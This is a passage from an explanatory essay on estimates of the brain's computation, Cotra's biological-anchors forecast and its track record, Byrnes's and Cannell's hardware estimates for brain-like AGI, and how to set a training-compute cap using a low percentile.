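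Another argument is that the neuron's shape limits the computation required. Signals reach a neuron through branching fibres called dendrites, which can process them on the way. Suppose that a neuron has 1,000 inputs, that adding each one takes 1 FLOP, and that the final decision to fire takes 10. The total is 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each make a similar decision about 100 inputs before passing on the result, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. The branches form a tree, which can't have more branching points than inputs, so even in the extreme case the total rises only about elevenfold.

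That argument works best if the model already updates every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate for synapses doesn't assume this, so if dendritic branches need updating every millisecond, having 100 or 1,000 of them per neuron could multiply the total by a similar factor. He considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions take.

The brain has other ways of signalling, but Carlsmith doubts that they would add much computation. Some chemical signals spread slowly through the space between cells and reach whole groups of neurons at once. By one estimate, it takes about 400 spikes to release a single packet of one such chemical. The brain also has about as many glia, or supporting cells, as neurons. Some glia help process information, but a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. These facts suggest that the other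 kinds of signalling add little computation, but they don't prove it, since a slow or rare process could still be complicated.

Carlsmith finds the arguments that his range is too high more persuasive than the arguments that it is too low. Groups of neurons are often redundant, and in one analysis about ten variables described the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Evolution was also limited to slow, unreliable parts that fit inside a skull, and could not redesign the brain from scratch.

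He illustrates the risk of overcounting with the V100, an older Nvidia chip. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. The same mistake with synapses could make the brain look far more powerful than it is. But an observer who doesn't understand a system can also leave out something essential, so the example is better evidence that an estimate could be far off than that it would be too high.

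### Scaling up from vision

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose work computers can already do, and to multiply the cost by the size of the rest. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it in 1988 to the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports edges and movement in one small patch of the visual field, ten times a second. In his experience with robots, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations:

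10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second.

The brain is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses. Scaling up from 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Moravec scaled mainly by mass and volume and got 10¹⁴.

The retina does more than Moravec allowed for. For example, it anticipates the path of a moving object and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's output would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Those figures depend heavily on how the networks would scale. One of them, built from recordings of salamander cells, takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict a single cell but would take only about 2.2 × 10¹⁰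 to predict 2,500, because the cells share most of the network. That reduces the computation per cell to about 10⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith used this lower figure, and he regards the results as only weak evidence that his main range is too low.

He also tried the visual cortex, the region that processes what the retina sends. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that identifies objects in photographs about as accurately as people do on a standard test, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping up with them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up, Carlsmith had to guess how much more computation fully human-level recognition would take and what share of the brain does the equivalent work. His middle guesses were a factor of 100 and a share of 0.01 to 0.1 per cent:

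10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's other guesses give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is close to the mechanistic range, but the agreement is weak evidence because he describes his inputs as "very made-up". The visual cortex also does much more than name objects. It fills in missing parts of a movement, and in mice it responds to the animal's own behaviour, so there may be no meaningful answer to what share of it an image classifier replaces. The calculation is still a rough check against a gross underestimate. The answer would be much higher than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s only if the network did a very small part of the visual cortex's work, or if human-level recognition took thousands of times more computation.

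### The limit set by the brain's energy

Physics may provide a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must give off a minimum amount of energy, k × T × ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 310 K × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

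The brain uses at most about 20 joules per second, so it can erase no more than about

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one, so with 8-bit numbers it erases at least 8 bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's power could therefore perform about 9 × 10²⁰ such operations per second. With existing designs for multiplication circuits, which erase about 512 bits per multiplication, it could perform about 10¹⁹ per second.

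These limits apply to a computer that works with ordinary FLOP, and the brain might not be one. In theory, a machine can carry out very long computations while erasing almost no information, if it keeps enough to reverse each step. Reproducing such a machine's work could take more FLOP/s than Landauer's principle seems to allow.

A machine of this kind would need extremely precise and efficient parts, which the brain doesn't seem to have. A typical spike in the cortex gives off more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Paul Christiano, a researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, was confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, its chemical fuel, to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second, which suggests a ceiling of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds such arguments about the brain's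 inefficiency stronger than those about how its algorithms erase information. The inefficiency arguments make a figure above 10²¹ FLOP/s unlikely, but they depend on judgements about biology as well as physics.

### Bandwidth and memory

Every figure so far assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. Carlsmith notes that memory and data movement are often the bottlenecks in AI and in brain simulation.

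Bandwidth, the rate at which a system moves data, can also be evidence about computation. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. A V100 GPU moves 10¹² bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. If evolution and chip designers balanced data movement and computation similarly, the brain should compute no faster than a V100, which performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

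AI Impacts, a research group, used the same idea and got a higher estimate. It treated each spike at a synapse as one step along a link in a network, and estimated that the brain takes 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ such steps per second. In a standard test of how fast computers take these steps, eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s of processing power for each step per second. At the same ratio, the brain would have 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, at least a hundred times Christiano's result. Carlsmith did not check either estimate and puts little weight on them. The balance between bandwidth and processing has changed over time even in computers, so there is no obvious ratio to apply to a brain.

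The V100 compares much less favorably with the brain on memory. If the brain stores about one byte at each synapse, it holds 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes. A V100 holds about 3 × 10¹⁰, so matching the brain's memory would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of them. Together they could perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, hundreds or thousands of times the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran into the memory problem in a well-known brain simulation. He didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

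The H100's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s doesn't show that one H100 could do everything a brain does. A rule that limits the number of chips, like MIRI's limit of 16 H100s outside declared facilities, restricts memory as well as speed, while a threshold in FLOP restricts only the number of operations. How much this difference matters depends on whether a capable AI needs anything like the brain's memory, which nobody knows.

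### What is enough and what is required

Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He sees a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. He reached these probabilities by weighing all four methods rather than calculating them with a formula. In an appendix, he gives more specific probabilities for one type of brain model, which he chose because it best fits the mechanistic evidence. His median for the speed needed to run it is around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

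The required speed is the lowest that would be enough with the best possible software, so it can't be higher than any speed that is enough. Carlsmith's first conclusion therefore implies that his median for the required speed is no higher than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and it could be much lower. His median for the brain model doesn't determine this median, because a program that works differently might need less. 10¹³ FLOP/s is the low end of a range of models that he finds plausible, not a floor or his 10th percentile.

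The brain can use far more computation than a task requires. A person who multiplies two long numbers mentally uses an enormous number of spikes, while a computer does it in one FLOP. Evolution didn't shape the brain for arithmetic, so the gap is probably smaller for skills such as vision. Christiano expects that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and also use most of its capacity. If he is right, a good estimate of the brain's computation would be close to the minimum needed to do everything a brain can, though an AI system could be dangerous without being able to do all of it.

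Finding the right software can also take far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Carlsmith estimated only the computation needed to run a system, although his colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates in her work on training. Supercomputers already exceeded 10¹⁷ FLOP/s when he wrote, but he stressed that this did not mean human-level AI was close.

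Aguirre noticed that his figure for AI at human speed, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, matches estimates for the brain. The width of Carlsmith's range also makes this match less significant, because figures up to a hundred times lower or ten times higher would fall within the range too.

### Emulating a brain

Some published figures for the brain are far higher than Carlsmith's because they estimate the computation needed to emulate a brain, not just to match its performance. A brain emulation is a program that copies a brain in physical detail, including its wiring, its activity and the way its connections change. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) contrasts emulations with modern AI models, which have a fundamentally different design. An AI matches the brain's performance if its results are as good as a person's, but an emulation must also reproduce the brain's internal processes.

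The inventor Ray Kurzweil has published figures of both kinds. In 1999 he multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 calculations per second to get the brain's capacity. In 2005 he scaled up from computer models of hearing and of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. He also gave a much higher upper bound for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce a personality, with 1,000 calculations for each spike at a synapse. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, estimated the cost of emulation at a series of levels in 2008. Carlsmith collected all these figures, which are not in identical units:

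| Source | What the computer has to do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Match performance, scaled up from the retina | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Match capacity, from a count of connections | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Match performance, scaled up from brain regions | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce a personality | up to 10¹⁹ |
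| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulate populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulate individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulate the chemistry of metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulate the random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

Sandberg and Bostrom's figures span 28 orders of magnitude, but most of that range reflects a choice about how much detail to copy. The 10⁴³ figure is for simulating single molecules, which isn't necessary to build an AI that writes software, so it is no reason to think that such an AI needs more computation. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants seemed to expect the necessary level of detail to lie between spiking neurons and metabolism, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists, and they were choosing a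 level for emulation, which is a stricter goal than matching the brain's performance.

Part of the gap between 10¹⁸ and Carlsmith's range arises because Sandberg and Bostrom generally counted time steps, while Carlsmith counted spikes. He also suspects an inconsistency in their table, because 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 FLOP per step and 1,000 steps per second multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, not 10¹⁸.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, reviewed the two decades of research since then. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. According to an overview of their findings, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the main obstacle is a shortage of experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms. Researchers may be able to emulate animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, within the decade, for a few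 hundred million dollars at most. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

The shortage of data also affects Carlsmith's estimate. No team has yet recorded the whole brain of any organism neuron by neuron. Better recordings would help settle how often neurons fire. To find out how simple a model of a neuron can be, researchers would also have to measure the signals arriving at each cell's synapses, which they couldn't do when Carlsmith wrote. More computing power alone won't narrow the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because it can't supply either measurement.

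## Whether the brain is a guide to the compute that dangerous AI needs

To compare Carlsmith's estimate with a threshold for total compute, one has to multiply it by a length of time, and the simplest choice is the time a person takes to grow up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at Carlsmith's central figure performs

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

by the age of 30. Forecasters call this total the lifetime anchor. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. Stopping at 18 years would lower every figure by 40 per cent, which hardly matters next to a range of four orders of magnitude.

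A single H100 would need 30 years to do the same work, but Meta's Prometheus data centre could do it in about 45 minutes. If AI models learned as efficiently as children do, a large company could already afford to train thousands of them. Today's models need far more experience than a child gets, so anyone who uses the lifetime anchor has to decide how much compute to add. They also have to decide whether a lifetime is the right period, since a baby's brain is the product of a very long evolution.

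### From one lifetime to all of evolution

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, by Carlsmith's colleague Cotra (2020), is the most detailed attempt to answer these questions. Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning a model that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She had in mind a model that could make the economy grow ten times faster, perhaps by automating science and engineering. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020, using six biological quantities, or anchors, as alternative starting points.

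For the lifetime anchor, Cotra began with 10²⁴ FLOP and multiplied it by about 1,000, for three reasons. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had trained on as much text as a person could read in roughly 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had practised for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with knowledge that an AI would have to acquire, such as a rough sense of how objects behave. By one comparison, people typically use 1,000 to 100,000 times more energy to manufacture something than nature uses to make its counterpart. She admits that the factor of 1,000 is somewhat arbitrary.

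She then adjusted her estimate because nobody had yet built transformative AI. Training AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, and companies would surely have spent much more if they had expected such a huge reward. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of totals up to 10²⁷. That raised the median for the lifetime anchor from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

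The evolution anchor covers the computation of every animal brain since the first neurons, some 600 million years ago. Cotra assumed that the typical animal over that period was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three more anchors start from the brain's speed and use the record of AI training to estimate how much practice a network that fast would need. Cotra's formula is

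C = F × H × K × Pᵅ

where C is again the training compute and P the number of parameters. F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much information as a person does in one second. K and α are constants estimated from earlier training runs, and K × Pᵅ is the number of examples the model needs. H is the effective horizon, which is how many subjective seconds the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it.

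Cotra illustrates the formula with a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes that it takes an hour of play to see how well the model is learning, and that the model performs 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and has 3 × 10⁹ parameters. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the result is

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)⁰·⁸ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

GPT-4 later took about that much. She assumed that a transformative model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and use 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central figure for the brain.

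The horizon was her largest uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution took many generations to produce that ability. Developers might therefore have to judge each version of a model by what it learns over months or years. But human teachers can reward a sensible step long before its results are known, and developers can break long tasks into short ones. Some researchers told her that most of the difficulty might lie in learning to predict what comes next, which gives a model feedback almost at once.

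The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon but only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact. She thought the anchor made more sense as a guess at how much of an ordinary network's training would need a long horizon.

She then gave each anchor a weight, her probability that it best describes the least compute that would be enough:

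| Anchor | Starting point | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's speed, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, as many parameters as DNA has bytes | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's speed, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain's speed, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
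| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

Cotra presents the combined distribution as a graph, but the table gives a rough idea of its percentiles. Anchors below the medium horizon have 35 per cent of the weight, and so do the possibilities above it, so the median should be near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The 10th percentile must be below 10³¹ FLOP, because half of the short-horizon weight (10 per cent of the total) is below that figure, as is most of the lifetime anchor's weight. Each anchor is spread over many orders of magnitude, so the 10th percentile could be much lower.

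Cotra turned compute requirements into dates by forecasting how fast methods would improve, chips would get cheaper and budgets would grow. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), her model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50 per cent by 2052. She rounded her own median to 2050. The result was sensitive to her assumptions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her probabilities for 2036 as 2 per cent on conservative assumptions, 18 per cent on her best guesses and 45 per cent on aggressive ones. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* records that she moved her median to 2040 in August 2022.

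### Whether biology constrains engineers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, attacked the whole method in a 2021 essay, calling it "the trick that never works". He argued that engineers can't infer how much computation they will need from how much the brain does, because they will build something that uses computation differently. He also argued that forecasters who don't understand how intelligence works can't correct for that difference by multiplying by a guess, or by averaging several such guesses.

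Yudkowsky also doubted that extra compute can make up for missing ideas at a steady rate. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years, which comes to a factor of roughly 10 to 30 over the decade before AlphaGo beat a leading professional Go player in 2016. Scott Alexander's account of the dispute, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, includes Yudkowsky's challenge to this reasoning, in which he asks readers to imagine reaching professional level at Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute but only the methods of 2006, when researchers were just learning how to train networks with many layers. He argues that nobody at the time would have known what to do with the extra compute.

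Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful. In the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the method limits when transformative AI is likely to arrive without trying to identify the year. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, and researchers may well find a cheaper one. The date when brute force becomes affordable is therefore a rough latest date for transformative AI, or what Epoch AI calls a "soft upper bound".

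Cotra was about 90 per cent confident that the amount of computation evolution used would be enough. By her figures, training AlphaStar took less computation than animal brains collectively perform in one second. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like creatures. Evolution was also wasteful, because populations were huge and survival often depended on luck. But her total of 10⁴¹ FLOP counts only the computation in animals' brains. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that repeating evolution would also mean simulating a world for the animals to live in, which could take far more computation, so her total may not be an upper bound.

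Karnofsky's reply reasonably defends the forecast, but Yudkowsky's objection holds when it comes to setting a compute cap. An upper bound is little help there, and Cotra's figures don't supply a lower bound. She excluded totals below 10²³ FLOP only because nobody had built transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and she wrote that estimates for later years might have to include smaller totals.

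### How the forecast has fared

The forecast now looks about twenty years too late. Alexander's February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes the error more to Cotra's growth rates than to her anchors. It draws on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson had expected "effective compute", the compute available multiplied by improvements in methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, mainly because better methods raised the value of each FLOP by 200 per cent a year, instead of the 30 per cent they had assumed. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

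GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. By a rough calculation, effective compute would cover that distance in about 21 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year and in about 11 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year, which moves the date from 2041 to 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow. Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

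Alexander also found that the choice of anchors made little difference. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's date, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. He wasn't sure whether this was due to good design or luck.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is much harsher. It argues that the number of nematodes has no bearing on how much computation it takes to produce intelligence, and that including it casts doubt on the method's other results. If an economist's forecast included a small chance of the Second Coming and an equal chance of help from aliens, the two might cancel out, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast. The essay also cites AI models that reason at length before they answer as the kind of change that Yudkowsky had expected and Cotra's model didn't allow for. Alexander thinks that change is too small to explain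 the error.

Both sides judge the forecast by its date, but a threshold depends on the amount of compute, and that part of the forecast remains largely untested. No model has yet made the economy grow ten times faster, so nobody knows whether the compute required is near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, assuming 2020 methods. A date around 2030 would fit many combinations of growth rates and compute requirements.

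### What happened when models passed 10²⁴ FLOP

If dangerous AI comes from further development of present methods, lawmakers have better evidence than the brain. Developers have trained many models on either side of 10²⁴ FLOP, and people have used them for years. These are estimates for some of the best known:

| Model | Year | Training compute | Multiple of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.3 |
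| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | over 10²⁶ FLOP | over 100 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 50 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 |

When a developer doesn't report the hardware or the running time, Epoch AI estimates the missing values from public information and comparisons with typical training runs. The figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are Epoch AI estimates, taken here from *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*. There are fewer estimates for the leading models of 2026, though compute was still rising quickly when Grok 4 was released.

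Google's PaLM passed the central lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 without any sudden change in what AI could do. Grok 4 has since passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure for the top of Carlsmith's range. AI did improve a great deal over this period. In 2020 Cotra considered GPT-3 much less useful than a person for virtually every job involving language. By February 2026, according to Alexander, the best models could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a day. By December they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But this improvement was spread over more than three orders of magnitude of compute and several years of better methods, and it gives no reason to treat 10²⁴ FLOP as a threshold.

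A fair test of Cotra's anchors has to allow for those better methods, because her totals assume the methods of 2020. If methods improved threefold a year, as in Alexander's figures, then five years of progress made each FLOP in 2025 worth about 240 in 2020. Grok 4's training would then be equivalent to

5 × 10²⁶ FLOP × 240 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

with 2020 methods. That is about twelve times the adjusted lifetime anchor, but roughly 80 times less than the short-horizon anchor and 250,000 times less than the medium-horizon one. The record therefore counts against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra thought unlikely anyway, and is consistent with all the others.

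The same adjustment limits what we can infer from the record about a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM is good evidence that this much training compute was not enough for catastrophe with 2022 methods, but R1 was far more capable and took only 1.6 times as much compute as PaLM. GPT-5 took at most half as much training compute as GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI was relying more on reasoning during use.

AI can also be dangerous without being transformative. A model could help someone make a biological weapon without being able to run an economy or do every task a person can. Regulators can test existing models for that ability, whereas an estimate of the whole brain's computation doesn't show how much of it the task requires. For present methods, trained models are therefore the better guide to what a given amount of compute can do and whether the result is dangerous.

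### A brain-like method on a gaming computer

The record would be a poor guide if the most dangerous AI came from a different method. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies AI that learns the way the brain does, considers this possibility in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He estimates how much hardware it would take to run an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Assuming that people already know how to build one and have had about three years to make it efficient, he gives a 75 per cent probability that a single gaming computer from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed. He gives an 85 per cent probability that a gaming computer from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

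Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes but prefers the lower estimate of the number of synapses, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arriving at synapses per second. He thinks one FLOP per spike is enough, so the total would be at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. An RTX 4090 graphics card can perform 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Byrnes regards even 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as very conservative, because it assumes that the program would imitate neurons. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies two numbers takes a laptop vastly more work than multiplying them directly. A nearly perfect imitation of a 1990 Super Nintendo console needed a computer with about 1,000 times the console's clock speed, while a rougher imitation that still ran the games needed only about eight times. Byrnes thinks that programmers who understood the brain's learning method could reduce the computation by a factor of perhaps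 100 by writing the method directly for a chip, but he doesn't justify that number.

Memory could still be a problem, since a brain with one byte at each synapse would hold 10¹⁴ bytes. Byrnes argues that most of this capacity is redundant. By comparing the brain with language models, he first estimated that an adult stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could hold and read in full 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That is several times more than the card can hold, and even with enough room, the card could read it all only ten times a second. Byrnes kept his probabilities the same, because he had already allowed for errors of this size and expects programmers to find ways around them.

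Training might not take much more hardware. An engineer's first 20 years take about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of the engineer's work. For AI models, Byrnes cites an estimate by Karnofsky that the equivalent ratio might be several hundred million. He can't fully explain the difference, but if a brain-like method had the brain's ratio, then at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s the training would take

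10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 6.3 × 10⁸ s ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP.

This training would take more than 20 years on a single RTX 4090, but about three months on 16 H100s at 50 per cent utilisation. The total compute is below every training threshold in current law. It is above the level at which the MIRI agreement would require approval, but a developer could do the training on a cluster small enough to escape the agreement's inspections.

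Jacob Cannell, who also writes about the brain and AI hardware, accepts the figure of 10¹⁴ spikes at synapses per second but thinks that Byrnes misjudges what a graphics card can do. The card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large blocks of numbers with few zeros among them. Connections in the brain are sparse, so a program that used such blocks would spend most of its time on zeros and, by Cannell's estimate, would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A program that skipped the zeros would have to fetch about one byte from memory for each FLOP, or 10¹⁴ bytes per second. The card can fetch only 10¹², so running the AGI would take about 100 cards. In other work, Cannell estimates that training would take around 1,000 cards.

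Cannell also argues that compressing the brain's information wouldn't help, because a compact program generally needs more computation to look things up. Byrnes replies that GPT-3 seems to do more useful thinking per FLOP than the brain's language areas, which wouldn't be true if the brain's large memory saved computation. Cannell thinks the two are roughly equal by that measure and adds that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much data. Another engineer commented that storing one byte for each connection would take 68 terabytes, or the memory of about 850 H100s.

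These replies make it much less likely that a hobbyist could run such a system at home, but they matter less for companies, since Prometheus has the power of about 760,000 H100s. They would also make a limit on chips more useful, because 1,000 chips are easier to find than one. Their effect on a limit measured in FLOP depends on how regulators count. If a program performed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, including operations on zeros, for 20 subjective years, it would use about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the European threshold. A program that skipped the zeros could do the same learning with a thousandth of that.

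Cotra's reasons for doubting the lifetime anchor challenge Byrnes at a more basic level. Decades of research have not come close to producing a learning method that needs as little experience as a child, and evolution may have built much useful structure into the brain before birth. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the necessary structure by trial and error. He says he is most likely to be badly wrong if researchers miss an important principle and make up for it with much more compute.

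His 75 per cent is the probability that the hardware would be enough if people already had the method. It doesn't include the chance that someone finds the method within, say, ten years. Byrnes was confident in 2023 that AI would need important new ideas before it could do science at von Neumann's level. Language models have improved so much since then that present methods may produce dangerous AI first, and if they do, the largest training runs are the right place to look for it. But someone could still find a brain-like method later.

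Byrnes disagrees with those who argue that the first AGI will be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest cluster, where regulators would see it, and that its owners could use it to defend against later, smaller ones. He thinks a startup or a university group might find the method first, because researchers try out far more ideas on small clusters than on large ones. On defence, he points out that powerful institutions have failed to ban risky research on viruses even though many capable people work in them. In his view, one or a few systems as able as von Neumann could probably create a pandemic, even if someone else owned a more capable system.

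Byrnes doesn't think the outcome depends much on whether training is cheap. Even if only a few closely monitored companies could train such a system, he expects its weights to leak eventually. Anyone with the right hardware could then run it, and many people could afford to train it further.

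## Choosing a low percentile instead of the best guess

A compute cap works only if it is below the danger point, the least training compute with which someone could make a catastrophically dangerous model while the cap is in force. Nobody knows where that point is, so forecasters can only assign probabilities to the possible values. If legislators set the cap at the median of that forecast, they accept a 50% chance that it is too high to rule out such a model. The chance of a catastrophe would be smaller, because a developer would still have to train the model and the model would have to do the harm.

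### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster's median for the danger point is 10²⁷ FLOP, and the probabilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) over powers of ten, with a standard deviation of two powers of ten. The forecaster then sees about a two-thirds chance that the danger point is between 10²⁵ and 10²⁹ FLOP.

The 5th percentile of a normal curve is 1.645 standard deviations below the median. In this case that is 3.29 powers of ten, so the 5th percentile is

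10²⁷ ÷ 10³·²⁹ ≈ 10²⁷ ÷ 2,000 ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The arithmetic mean is at the other extreme. For this kind of curve, with a standard deviation of s powers of ten, the mean is s² × ln 10 ÷ 2 powers of ten above the median. If s = 2, the difference is 4.6 powers of ten, a factor of about 40,000, so the mean is 4 × 10³¹ FLOP. About 99 per cent of the probability lies below that figure, so a cap at the mean would almost certainly be too high.

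"The most likely value" is ambiguous. The most likely power of ten is 10²⁷ FLOP, but the probability per single FLOP is highest at about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in ten minutes. An instruction to set the cap at the most likely value could therefore mean either of two figures about nine orders of magnitude apart.

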